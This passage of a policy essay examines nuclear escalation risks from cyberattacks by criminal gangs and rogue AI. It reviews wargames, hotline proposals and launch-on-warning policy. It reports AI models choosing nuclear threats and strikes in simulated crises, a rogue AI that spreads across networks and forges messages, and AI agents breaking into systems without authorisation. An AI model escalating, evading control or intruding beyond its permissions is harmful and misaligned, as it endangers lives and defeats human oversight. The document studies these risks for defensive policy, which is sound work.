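The greatest danger is that another nuclear power would retaliate. Vermeer writes that, without prior communication and convincing signals of intent, the attack would look "exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike". He thinks even America's partners might respond with nuclear weapons.

The earlier calculation of when a leader gains by striking first helps explain why. American missiles in flight would bring q, the chance that a rival is attacking, close to 1. The pulse could also damage radars and communications, which would raise D, the extra loss from waiting. Because a high-altitude explosion can do this damage, strategists have long expected a real first strike to begin with one. Russia's published principles allow nuclear use after it receives reliable data on a missile launch or after an attack disrupts its nuclear forces, and this attack could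 meet both conditions. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first would not restrain it once American weapons were exploding overhead.

Other governments could not tell from warning satellites whether the warheads would explode in space or on a city. Washington could announce its purpose in advance, but a government planning a real first strike could make the same announcement. Other leaders would be more likely to believe the announcement if the AI was visibly attacking their own countries and they had agreed to the plan before the launch.

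Getting that agreement would require communications everyone trusted. In one run of Robot Insurgency, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. American leaders might therefore have to explain a nuclear launch over lines the AI could cut or use to send false messages. Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to China, but it would help only if it already existed and did not depend on those lines.

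### Vermeer's verdict

Vermeer concludes that high-altitude nuclear explosions may not be a viable way to counter a rogue AI. They would work only if enough equipment failed, the United States had enough suitable weapons, the explosions harmed the AI more than its human opponents, and no other nuclear power retaliated on a large scale. He considers it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, especially for a worldwide attack.

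His case is convincing partly because the attack looks like a poor choice whether or not the AI has spread widely. If it is running in a known group of data centres, officials can cut their power instead. If it has spread across the world's computers, the United States would need hundreds of nuclear explosions and might still miss some copies.

Vermeer still suggests that the nuclear option could be an "absolute last resort" if everything else failed, and his other two methods might well fail. The first is to disrupt the internet. The United States could try to shut down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based there, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest internet exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic,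 but the AI could use the remaining routes. The second method is to release programs that hunt the AI or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer finds this more promising, but such programs are speculative and could themselves escape control.

He therefore emphasizes preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries before one begins. Without that preparation, a president could quickly run out of alternatives and begin to consider the last resort. The president would also have to be sure that the AI was as dangerous as it appeared, and much of the evidence would come through networks the AI might be able to manipulate.

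## Experiments on deadlines, cyber threats and the choice to escalate

The earlier calculation of when a leader gains by striking first implies that an attack on a country's nuclear command makes a first strike more tempting, because it raises D, the extra damage from going second. The RAND exercise could not test this because its players made no nuclear decisions. A larger series of wargames did test it, and most of the results were the opposite of what the calculation implies.

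### Teams with a weakness in their nuclear command

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams (*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023) at sites including military colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience.

Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power called Our State. In the first crisis, a neighbour of equal strength, Other State, takes over a disputed region inside Our State's borders and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The teams wrote a plan for each crisis. Nobody played Other State, which made the plans easier to compare.

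The researchers varied two pieces of information. Some teams learned that they had a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons, and some learned that Other State had the same kind of weapon to use against them. The researchers randomly assigned each team to receive both pieces of information, one or neither.

| What the team had | Went on nuclear alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
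|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon and weakness | 38 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Cyber weapon only | 41 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Weakness only | 28 per cent | None |
| Neither | 28 per cent | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, no team cited fear of losing its weapons in its plan as the reason for firing them. About 60 per cent of the players who had only the weakness said it made them more cautious about nuclear use in the first crisis, and 48 per cent said so in the second. Several doubted their own weapons would work.

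That doubt exposes a gap in the earlier formula, which assumed that a first strike would succeed. Suppose instead that the order to strike gets through with probability s, and that a failed attempt still starts the war and lets the rival land the first blow. Striking then costs W + (1 − s)D on average, and the leader gains by it only if

q > (W + (1 − s)D) / (W + D)

When W is 100 and D is 50, the threshold is 0.67 if the order is certain to work and 0.83 if it has an even chance of working. A leader who distrusts the command system therefore has reason to wait as well as to hurry.

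A cyber weapon that disarms the rival has the opposite effect. Being struck first would still mean a loss of 150, but suppose striking first now means a loss of only 40. The threshold falls to 40/150, or 0.27. Teams with a cyber weapon behaved much as this predicts. In the second crisis, 82 per cent of those with only the weapon used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had the weakness. Nineteen teams planned to combine a cyberattack on Other State's nuclear command with other attacks on its nuclear forces, such as air strikes.

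Some of the players' confidence in the cyber weapon was misplaced. The researchers had described the weapon and the weakness in nearly identical words, with the same warnings about uncertainty, but players trusted the weapon more than they feared the weakness. In the second crisis, over 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon included one in their plans.

A state attacked by a criminal gang most resembles the teams that had a weakness but no weapon, because the gang has no nuclear forces to disarm. None of those teams used nuclear weapons, which is reassuring. But if the teams were spread evenly, each condition had only about 29, and zero out of 29 is compatible with a true rate of nuclear use of up to about 10 per cent. The players had also only read about the weakness. Nobody cut their communications during the crisis, and they knew which state had the means to do so.

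### Delegated and automated launch

Many teams tried to compensate for the weakness by letting junior commanders fire without a new order or by automating the launch. One team ordered commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell Other State about this order. This might deter Other State, but if a gang disabled the network, the commanders would have standing orders to fire at a country that had done nothing.

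In a follow-up article, Schneider (2026) argues that the danger depends on how a state builds its networks. Relying on a few central hubs makes a network efficient but also makes a disabling attack look feasible, which encourages deliberate escalation. Complex networks that mix nuclear and conventional functions raise the risk of inadvertent or accidental use. It is hard to reduce both risks at once, because extra links between hubs protect a network from a single attack but also add complexity.

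Governments might also automate their weapons to make threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this with a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks its forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version President Putin would make the final decision, and in the other a computer would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected the NATO attack.

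They gave the story to 800 British citizens in 2023, to about 1,060 more in 2024 with milder wording, and then to 117 members of parliament. Each citizen read one version, while the members of parliament read both in random order. In the first survey, people who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the other version. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 per cent of the other group. All three surveys gave some support to the idea that automation strengthens a threat, although the results were not fully consistent.

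Many citizens in the first survey supported defying even the automated threat. Respondents had read in the story that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its rivals of this. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system, the best-known precedent, was only partly automatic. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

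An automated threat works only on an opponent who can back down. A gang or a rogue AI that ignored the threat, or did not know about it, could still trigger the launch system. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a non-state actor might also hack such a system to start a war between its enemies. Against attacks of this kind, the state would risk a mistaken launch without gaining any deterrence.

### Three AI models and a deadline

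In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied a different source of pressure, a deadline after which defeat is final. He had the AI models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Across the 21 games, each model played one game against a copy of itself.

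On every turn, each side announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action from a list of 30, which ran from complete surrender to nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Payne also simulated accidents by giving any nuclear move, even a threat, a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into a more violent one. Only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

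Coverage of the study focused on the 95 per cent figure, which has referred to different things. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), from King's College London, reports that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of simulations. The paper also gives this figure for games with tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets with smaller weapons. All-out nuclear war was much rarer.

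| Model | Nuclear threats or alerts | Tactical use or beyond | Threats to destroy cities, or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 per cent | 86 per cent | 64 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 per cent | 79 per cent | 29 per cent | 7 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 93 per cent | 64 per cent | 36 per cent | 14 per cent |

The figures for tactical use may be slightly too high. Payne counted every action at or above a certain level, and the list ranks threats to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike. So a model that only threatened cities would count as having used a nuclear weapon. He mentions three strategic threats that came before any nuclear use.

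All-out war occurred three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it had been told that the enemy was about to attack. The other two began when GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in another, and simulated accidents turned both into all-out war.

GPT-5.2 also changed the most under a deadline. In games without one, it crossed the tactical threshold 17 per cent of the time and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the threshold every time and won six of eight games. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it ordered a limited nuclear strike after writing that there was "no future turn to recover".

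GPT-5.2's opponents had predicted its next moves from its earlier restraint. In one game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12 and predicted that GPT-5.2 would go no further than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from its training, in which human raters reward answers they approve of. If so, the training seems to have set a high threshold for nuclear use, which the model could still cross when it faced certain defeat. He acknowledges that outsiders cannot prove this without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

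### What the deadline changed

The games with deadlines also had different stories. Those without a deadline concerned alliances and shifts in power between states. In two of the four scenarios with a deadline, the model's country faced destruction or its government faced overthrow. According to one briefing, success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

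The contest over minerals is better evidence, because nobody's survival was at stake, yet GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games. But that scenario gave everything to whichever side held more territory at the end, so players had an unusually strong reason to gamble before the deadline. Payne also mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 received the warning of an imminent attack without an enforced deadline and chose to de-escalate. Those rounds would be the best comparison, but his list of open-ended games does not include one with the imminent-attack scenario.

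Payne's deadline also differs from the one a president faces after a missile warning, because it limited the number of moves rather than the time to think about each one. It is closer to the deadline facing a government that is losing a border war and expects a ceasefire to make its losses permanent. That situation could arise in the later stages of escalating retaliation, but it has little to do with the first hours after a bombing.

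The rules made escalation attractive too. Territory decided the winner, and dead civilians did not count against either side. None of the models ever chose one of the eight concessions on the list. This might reflect something about the models, but a player who wants to win under these rules has little reason to concede.

### Nuclear use by the side that is losing

A second set of AI simulations gave much lower rates of nuclear use. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, Leo Keay writes that leaders in his simulations tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a regional conventional war, rather than waiting until their state was close to collapse. Nuclear use usually remained limited and seldom brought a clear victory.

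In *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, Keay and Peters (2026) simulated a war over Taiwan in 2030. They ran each version about 100 times, varying conditions such as the strength of alliances and leaders' appetite for risk. In the basic version, China used nuclear weapons first in about 15 per cent of runs and the United States in about 5 per cent. When the United States began the war with a nuclear strike on the invasion force, about 14 per cent of runs ended in a general nuclear exchange.

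Keay and Peters argue that a larger American arsenal of non-strategic nuclear weapons, such as intermediate-range missiles and bombs carried by fighter aircraft, would deter China. China used nuclear weapons first in about 10 per cent of the runs where the United States had this larger arsenal, compared with 15 per cent where it did not. With 100 runs of each version, that difference could easily be due to chance.

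One copy of GPT-5.1 played both sides, so neither side could face an unexpected move. Before the game began, the researchers had also given the model data from an exercise with 15 human players. Keay says that this kind of exercise supports his conclusion about when leaders use nuclear weapons, but the model's agreement with the human results is weak support because it already had those results.

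The conclusion is still plausible because it resembles published doctrine. One of Kidwai's four conditions for Pakistani nuclear use was the destruction of much of the country's army or air force. If the victim of a militant attack does that much damage in conventional retaliation, the state most likely to use nuclear weapons may therefore be the one hosting the militants.

### Human judgement and too much information

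Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He is more concerned about AI that advises human strategists and shapes their discussions.

Slovic and Lin (2026) develop that concern in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin works on cyber policy. They argue that existing AI can make nuclear war more likely by amplifying blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation, and giving leaders more information than they can absorb in a crisis. One blind spot is psychic numbing, in which people's concern fails to keep pace with the number of lives at stake.

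A simple illustration shows how extra information can hurt. Suppose that 50 separate AI tools watch for signs of an attack, and that each raises a false alarm on one day in a hundred. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39

Even though every tool is 99 per cent reliable, officials would face a false alarm on about 40 per cent of days. If they waited for two tools to agree, this would fall to about 9 per cent. But the errors may not be independent, because several tools that draw on the same false report would all raise a false alarm.

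*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, a June 2026 article on the psychology of nuclear decisions, includes decision-support software among its remedies, provided that the designers allow for the limits of human thinking. It also questions the assumption behind much of deterrence theory that leaders with clear information will weigh costs against benefits and refrain from attacking.

Peter W. Singer, who writes about military technology, had already argued in AI Frontiers that people remain the danger. He thinks researchers and policymakers are so fixated on AI launching nuclear weapons that they neglect more realistic threats. Singer, Slovic and Lin all expect a human to make the final decision, so they agree more than the titles of their articles suggest. Singer differs from Slovic and Lin mainly in how much he blames a bad decision on the software that informed it.

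There is little direct evidence on that point. In early 2023 CSIS ran randomised crisis games for people with at least ten years' experience in national security, and varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI. *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on their strategy. That favours Singer slightly, but the games tested beliefs about a rival's AI, while Slovic and Lin worry about what happens when leaders rely on their own AI.

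### From games to leaders

The human players were far more reluctant than the AI models to use nuclear weapons. Only 9 per cent of teams in the second cyber crisis used them, even though the enemy was invading and considering a nuclear strike. One player who pushed for nuclear use reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team. The games differ too much for a direct comparison, but Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which AI models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same US–China crisis.

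This makes Payne's study better evidence about AI advisers than about presidents. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, wargames are mainly meant to put human players in situations for which there is little real data. The models may have learned some of their attitudes from Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. The commentary suggests that nuclear strategists should now consider how their work will shape what AI systems learn about nuclear war. Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested, so the behaviour of GPT-5.2 in particular may not persist in later models.

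Human players also do not risk their families or careers in a three-hour game, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. They may be too bold because nobody will die, or too restrained because they do not feel the fear and anger that would follow a real attack. Voters' anger could also affect a real decision. *Atomic Responsiveness*, a survey experiment with British parliamentarians and with British and American officials, found that strong public support made them more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a country without nuclear weapons. The 2013 survey on strikes against Al Qaeda suggests that such support might exist.

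The largest gap in these experiments is that every opponent was a state. Players did not have to work out who had attacked them, and they always had a government to threaten or make concessions to. The results therefore apply most to escalating retaliation between two governments already fighting, and least to cases where a government blames the wrong culprit.

### An experiment on the missing case

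The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on how people and AI make decisions together under pressure. A similar game could test decisions after an attack by a non-state actor.

Teams of five would form the cabinet of a nuclear power during a military standoff with a nuclear rival. A cyberattack then causes serious damage. In every game a criminal gang is responsible, but the first evidence is ambiguous and the rival is the obvious suspect. For half of the teams the attack blacks out the capital, and for the other half it disables the country's early-warning radars. Each team would also play under one of three time limits:

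- 20 minutes to decide
- two hours to decide, with no new evidence
- two hours to decide, with a report after one hour that points to the gang

Before any discussion, each player would privately estimate the chance that the rival was responsible for the attack and the chance that it was about to launch nuclear missiles. Planted clues can greatly raise the first estimate without justifying a nuclear strike, so it matters whether players keep the two estimates separate. The team would then choose its response, which could include raising the nuclear alert level, delegating launch authority or attacking the rival. A second team could play the rival and see any alert the first team ordered, which would show whether each side's fear increases the other's.

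Nuclear use is so rare in these games that it would be hard to study directly. Researchers would need about 140 teams for each of two time limits, or 2,100 players in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 5 to 15 per cent between them. For the same chance of detecting a rise in nuclear alerts from 30 to 55 per cent, they would need about 60 teams for each limit, or 900 players. That is one and a half times as many players as Schneider and colleagues recruited, but it is feasible.

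The most useful part of the experiment would be the comparison between time limits. If teams with two hours and no new evidence are calmer than teams with 20 minutes, time to think helps even without new information. If only the teams that receive the report stand down, extra time will help real leaders only when somebody can use it to find out who attacked them.

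## Proposals for incident channels, human control and longer decision time

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about dangerous AI incidents. Other proposals are to keep AI out of launch decisions, look for weaknesses in nuclear systems before an attacker finds them, or give leaders longer to decide. All of these measures deal mainly with mistakes made in fear or in a hurry, and would do little to prevent nuclear retaliation against a known attacker.

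### The US–China channel

After President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council confirmed the agreement in nearly the same words but wrote "AI" instead of "SI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two sides would next try to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state actors (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*).

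The U.S. and Chinese governments have not said which incidents would justify using the planned AI incident channel or what they would tell each other, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its big AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then, he said, agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably assign technical staff to the job.

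Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent getting into websites or other systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer reports but would miss some of the most dangerous cases, such as the earlier example of an American model getting into a Chinese navy supply system without harming anyone. A better threshold would depend on the target as well as the damage.

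The channel mainly addresses the risk of blaming the wrong party. It can also slow escalating retaliation if the victim hears an explanation before it strikes back. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI took weeks to find its model's intrusion in Australia. Companies and governments may also hesitate to describe an incident that exposes their weaknesses. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in a period of tension would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

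Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a separate military hotline for AI incidents. His proposals appeared with those of Melanie Sisson, an American researcher, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A single intrusion by a gang could set off such an exchange.

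According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, officials could use the military hotline to say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. "Still under investigation" is the safest message in the first hours, because even a sincere denial could turn out to be wrong, and the other side would then trust the next message less. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the hotline.

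### Who answers the telephone

Direct contact has a mixed record in real crises.

| Crisis | Contact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attack on an American ship, 1967 | President Johnson used the Moscow hotline to explain why American aircraft were flying to the scene | Soviet leaders did not have to guess |
| India and Pakistan, 2001–02 | The military hotline was idle | The United States carried messages |
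| September 11, 2001 | Condoleezza Rice reached President Putin the same morning | Russia lowered its readiness |
| India's accidental missile launch, 2022 | India reportedly did not use the military hotline, and admitted the mistake two days later | Pakistan did not retaliate |
| Chinese balloon over the United States, 2023 | Chinese officials refused to take American calls | The crisis line was useless |
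| India and Pakistan, May 10, 2025 | An Indian general missed his Pakistani counterpart's first call, and they spoke about six hours later | They agreed on a ceasefire |

The 1967 case most closely matches the purpose of the new channel. A third party had attacked, the American response might have alarmed Moscow, and a short message explained that response. The India–Pakistan line was useful in 2025 once both governments were ready to stop, but it did not prevent three days of escalation.

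Incident channels are harder to make work with China. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. For much the same reason, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University concludes in *Triumph or Procrastination?*, published by War on the Rocks, that the incident channel is unlikely to be useful.

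American officials should therefore expect silence at first and not treat it as a sign of guilt. If Beijing would say nothing for a day whether or not it had ordered an attack, its silence is not evidence either way. The two governments could also agree in advance on a holding message, such as "we have received your question and are investigating", which a duty officer could send without asking the leadership.

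Using incident channels regularly would also help. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular communication before anything goes wrong. One example is India and Pakistan's yearly exchange of lists of nuclear sites, which continued through the 2002 standoff.

### A state that blames its own AI

A guilty government could also use an incident channel to deny responsibility. It could order a cyberattack, wait for the accusation, and reply that an AI system had acted on its own, which would be believable after the events of 2026.

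The earlier condition for deterring a sponsor, (p − r) × L > G, also applies to a government considering a direct attack. In the earlier example, the loss from punishment (L) was 100, the probability of punishment was 0.5 for a guilty government (p) and 0.1 for an innocent one (r), and the gain (G) was 20. The left side was 40, so the threat was enough to deter. If the AI excuse works three times in five, p falls to 0.2 and the left side falls to 10, which is less than the gain, so the threat no longer deters the attack.

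Rejecting every such excuse doesn't solve the problem. Governments whose companies really had lost control of a model would then be punished as well. If that raised r to 0.35, the left side would be 15, still below 20.

A more promising answer is to place demands on any government that claims an accident, without treating the claim as a confession. Bessent has said that OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents", was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Governments could apply the same principle to each other. One that claimed an accident would have to name the company, hand over the model's records, shut the model down and pay for the damage. An innocent government could meet these demands, while a guilty one would have to forge a company's records well enough to fool investigators. AI has made such forgery easier, so the records would be only part of the evidence.

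The timing of a report also matters. Suppose that a government that had ordered an intrusion would report it before the victim noticed in 2 per cent of cases, and that an innocent government would do so in 40 per cent. An early report would then lower the probability of guilt from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. OpenAI emailed Services Australia before the agency had noticed the intrusion.

### Keeping people in control

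In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), an article by a retired American general, treats their statement as evidence of a growing international consensus. Presidents Trump and Xi appear to have gone further in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

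The Shenzhen understanding is hard to assess because it appeared in no written statement after the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation, how much human involvement is enough, or how anyone would check.

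Sisson proposes that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and control or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on nuclear use or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could otherwise use the phrase for very different amounts of machine autonomy.

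None of these rules binds a non-state actor. Two governments can keep them because each wants the other to do the same, but a criminal gang has nothing to offer in return, and a rogue AI is by definition outside the control of anyone who could order it to comply.

Requiring a person to approve every nuclear launch would still reduce the danger from such attackers, because a gang that feeds false data into a warning system would also have to deceive that person. This would deal with part of the threat to nuclear forces. North Korea's neighbours would gain more from it than the United States and China would, because of North Korea's law on automatic strikes.

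Sisson's rule could also help with attribution. If a named officer has to approve each cyberattack on nuclear command, a government accused of one can search its approvals and know within hours whether it ordered the attack. At present it might have to ask several agencies what their software had been doing. The search would not cover a model that had escaped from a private company, so the government might still only be able to say that no official had ordered the attack and that it was asking its companies.

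The main weakness of Sisson's rule is that it permits attacks ordered by people. If American officials found Chinese software in a warning network, knowing that a person had put it there would not reassure them. They also might not be able to tell whether it was there for spying or to prepare for an attack, the problem Acton describes. A ban on all intrusions into nuclear command would be more reassuring, but each government would suspect the other of cheating, since both want to know what the other's forces are doing.

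A human in charge can also be badly informed, as American officers were by the false report about a Chinese ship. NTI's article *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* raises the question of what human control means if leaders depend on AI-written assessments, or have so little time that they must rely on AI to keep up.

### Safety reviews and backup links

NTI proposes fail-safe reviews, which each nuclear power could start on its own. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the article, wants every country with nuclear weapons to carry out new reviews that take account of AI. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but she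 thinks this may no longer be true.

*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington research group, also recommends including AI in reviews of the American arsenal. AI could help with the reviews. Participants in a February meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) discussed using it for lower-risk work such as finding software flaws. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association suggests in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block any AI action leading towards nuclear escalation.

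Reviews address the threat to nuclear forces directly. A review might find that a warning centre depends on a commercial network, which a gang could disable without knowing that the centre used it. The risk is that officials would review their own work in secret and approve it. A review also goes out of date quickly if suppliers keep updating the software.

Backup communications serve the same purpose, provided that the backups do not share a weakness. Suppose that a command centre has three links and an attack would cut each with probability 0.2. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that one flaw disables all of them together, it rises to

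0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.058

The shared flaw accounts for most of the remaining danger, so a fourth link running the same software would hardly help.

Leaders also need backup links to each other. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues work, is developing CATALINK, a crisis communications system meant to keep working when ordinary networks fail. Such a system could have helped the RAND players who feared that a rogue AI had compromised the world's telecommunications, though it could not ensure that anyone would answer.

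### Waiting before a launch

An older proposal is to give up launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles before the enemy's warheads land. Kimball urges the nuclear powers to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. A participant in the February meeting similarly argued that slow human diplomacy can calm a crisis that faster decisions would make worse.

The case for waiting is strongest when leaders already fear an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's sensors would report a real missile attack 95 per cent of the time, and that the daily chance of an equally convincing false warning is one in 10,000. On a quiet day, leaders might put the chance of a real attack at one in a million, and a warning would raise their estimate to just under 1 per cent. In a severe crisis, they might start at one in 100, and the same warning would raise their estimate to 99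 per cent, above both of the earlier thresholds for striking first.

Suppose that hackers have damaged the sensors and the chance of a false warning has risen to one in 100. The correct estimate during the crisis falls to 49 per cent, below both thresholds, but leaders who do not know about the damage will still put it at 99 per cent. Waiting until a warhead has exploded protects them from this mistake, because hackers can fake a radar track but not a nuclear explosion.

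Military planners object that the country could lose its silo-based missiles if it waits, and the IDA study gives this as one reason for prompt nuclear use. A rival that was sure of the delay could plan to destroy them, along with the president and the command system, and might be more tempted to try. A public promise to wait would also be hard to verify, so it might weaken deterrence without reassuring anyone.

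The objection is weaker for a country with missile submarines. The United States keeps about 400 warheads on missiles in silos and more than twice as many on submarines, so a rival that destroyed every silo would still face devastating retaliation. The part about the command system is harder to answer, because submarines deter an attack only if someone with authority survives to give the order and can reach them. A government that gives up launch on warning therefore has to spend more on protecting its leaders and communications.

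For Pakistan or North Korea, which depend mainly on missiles on land, the objection is stronger.

One compromise would keep the ability to launch on warning but require both satellites and ground radars to confirm the attack. This rule would reduce errors, but in Blair's timetable it could leave the president only about two minutes to decide. The president would have hours only if the country waited until after the first explosions to retaliate.

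Ending launch on warning would make a false missile warning in the days after an attack much less dangerous. It might also calm the rival, which would have less reason to fear a hasty launch if it believed the policy had ended. It would not directly affect a nuclear reply to a bombing or a blackout, or the early stages of escalating retaliation, because such attacks put no missiles in flight.

### One crisis with and without the measures

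Imagine that American and Chinese ships are facing each other near Taiwan when a cyberattack cuts off power and hospital systems in Seattle, killing 300 people. The attack also interrupts some of the data from American early-warning satellites. It was carried out by a criminal gang seeking a ransom, which used a Chinese AI model on rented computers in China and did not know the attack would affect the satellites.

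| Time | Without the measures | With the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Officials lose much of their warning data and suspect a Chinese first strike | A safety review has already found the weak point, and a backup link restores most of the data |
| Hour 3 | The president raises the nuclear alert level | The president keeps it unchanged and sends Beijing a question about the computers |
| Hour 6 | China sees the alert and disperses its mobile missiles | A Chinese duty officer sends the agreed holding message |
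| Hour 20 | A faulty sensor reports missiles, and the president has minutes to decide | The same report arrives, the president waits, and nothing explodes |
| Day 3 | If nobody has launched, the United States bombs a Chinese cyber unit | China hands over records from the rented computers |
| Week 3 | Investigators identify the gang during a war | Investigators identify the gang |

The least certain assumption in the right-hand column is that China cooperates. If Beijing stayed silent, as it did over the balloon, the backup link and the decision to wait would still work, because they depend only on the United States. The president could get past hour 20 without a nuclear launch. By day 3, however, the only visible evidence would point to computers in China, and American voters would be demanding a response to 300 deaths. The United States might still bomb the cyber unit. Without an answer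 from China, the measures would remove much of the danger of a hurried nuclear launch but leave most of the danger of escalating retaliation.

If China were guilty, the holding message would be a lie, and Beijing would have gained three days to move its ships and prepare its next attack. American commanders would have good reason to resent the delay. But the submarines would still be at sea, and the president could send more ships to the region and strengthen the defences of other power grids while waiting.
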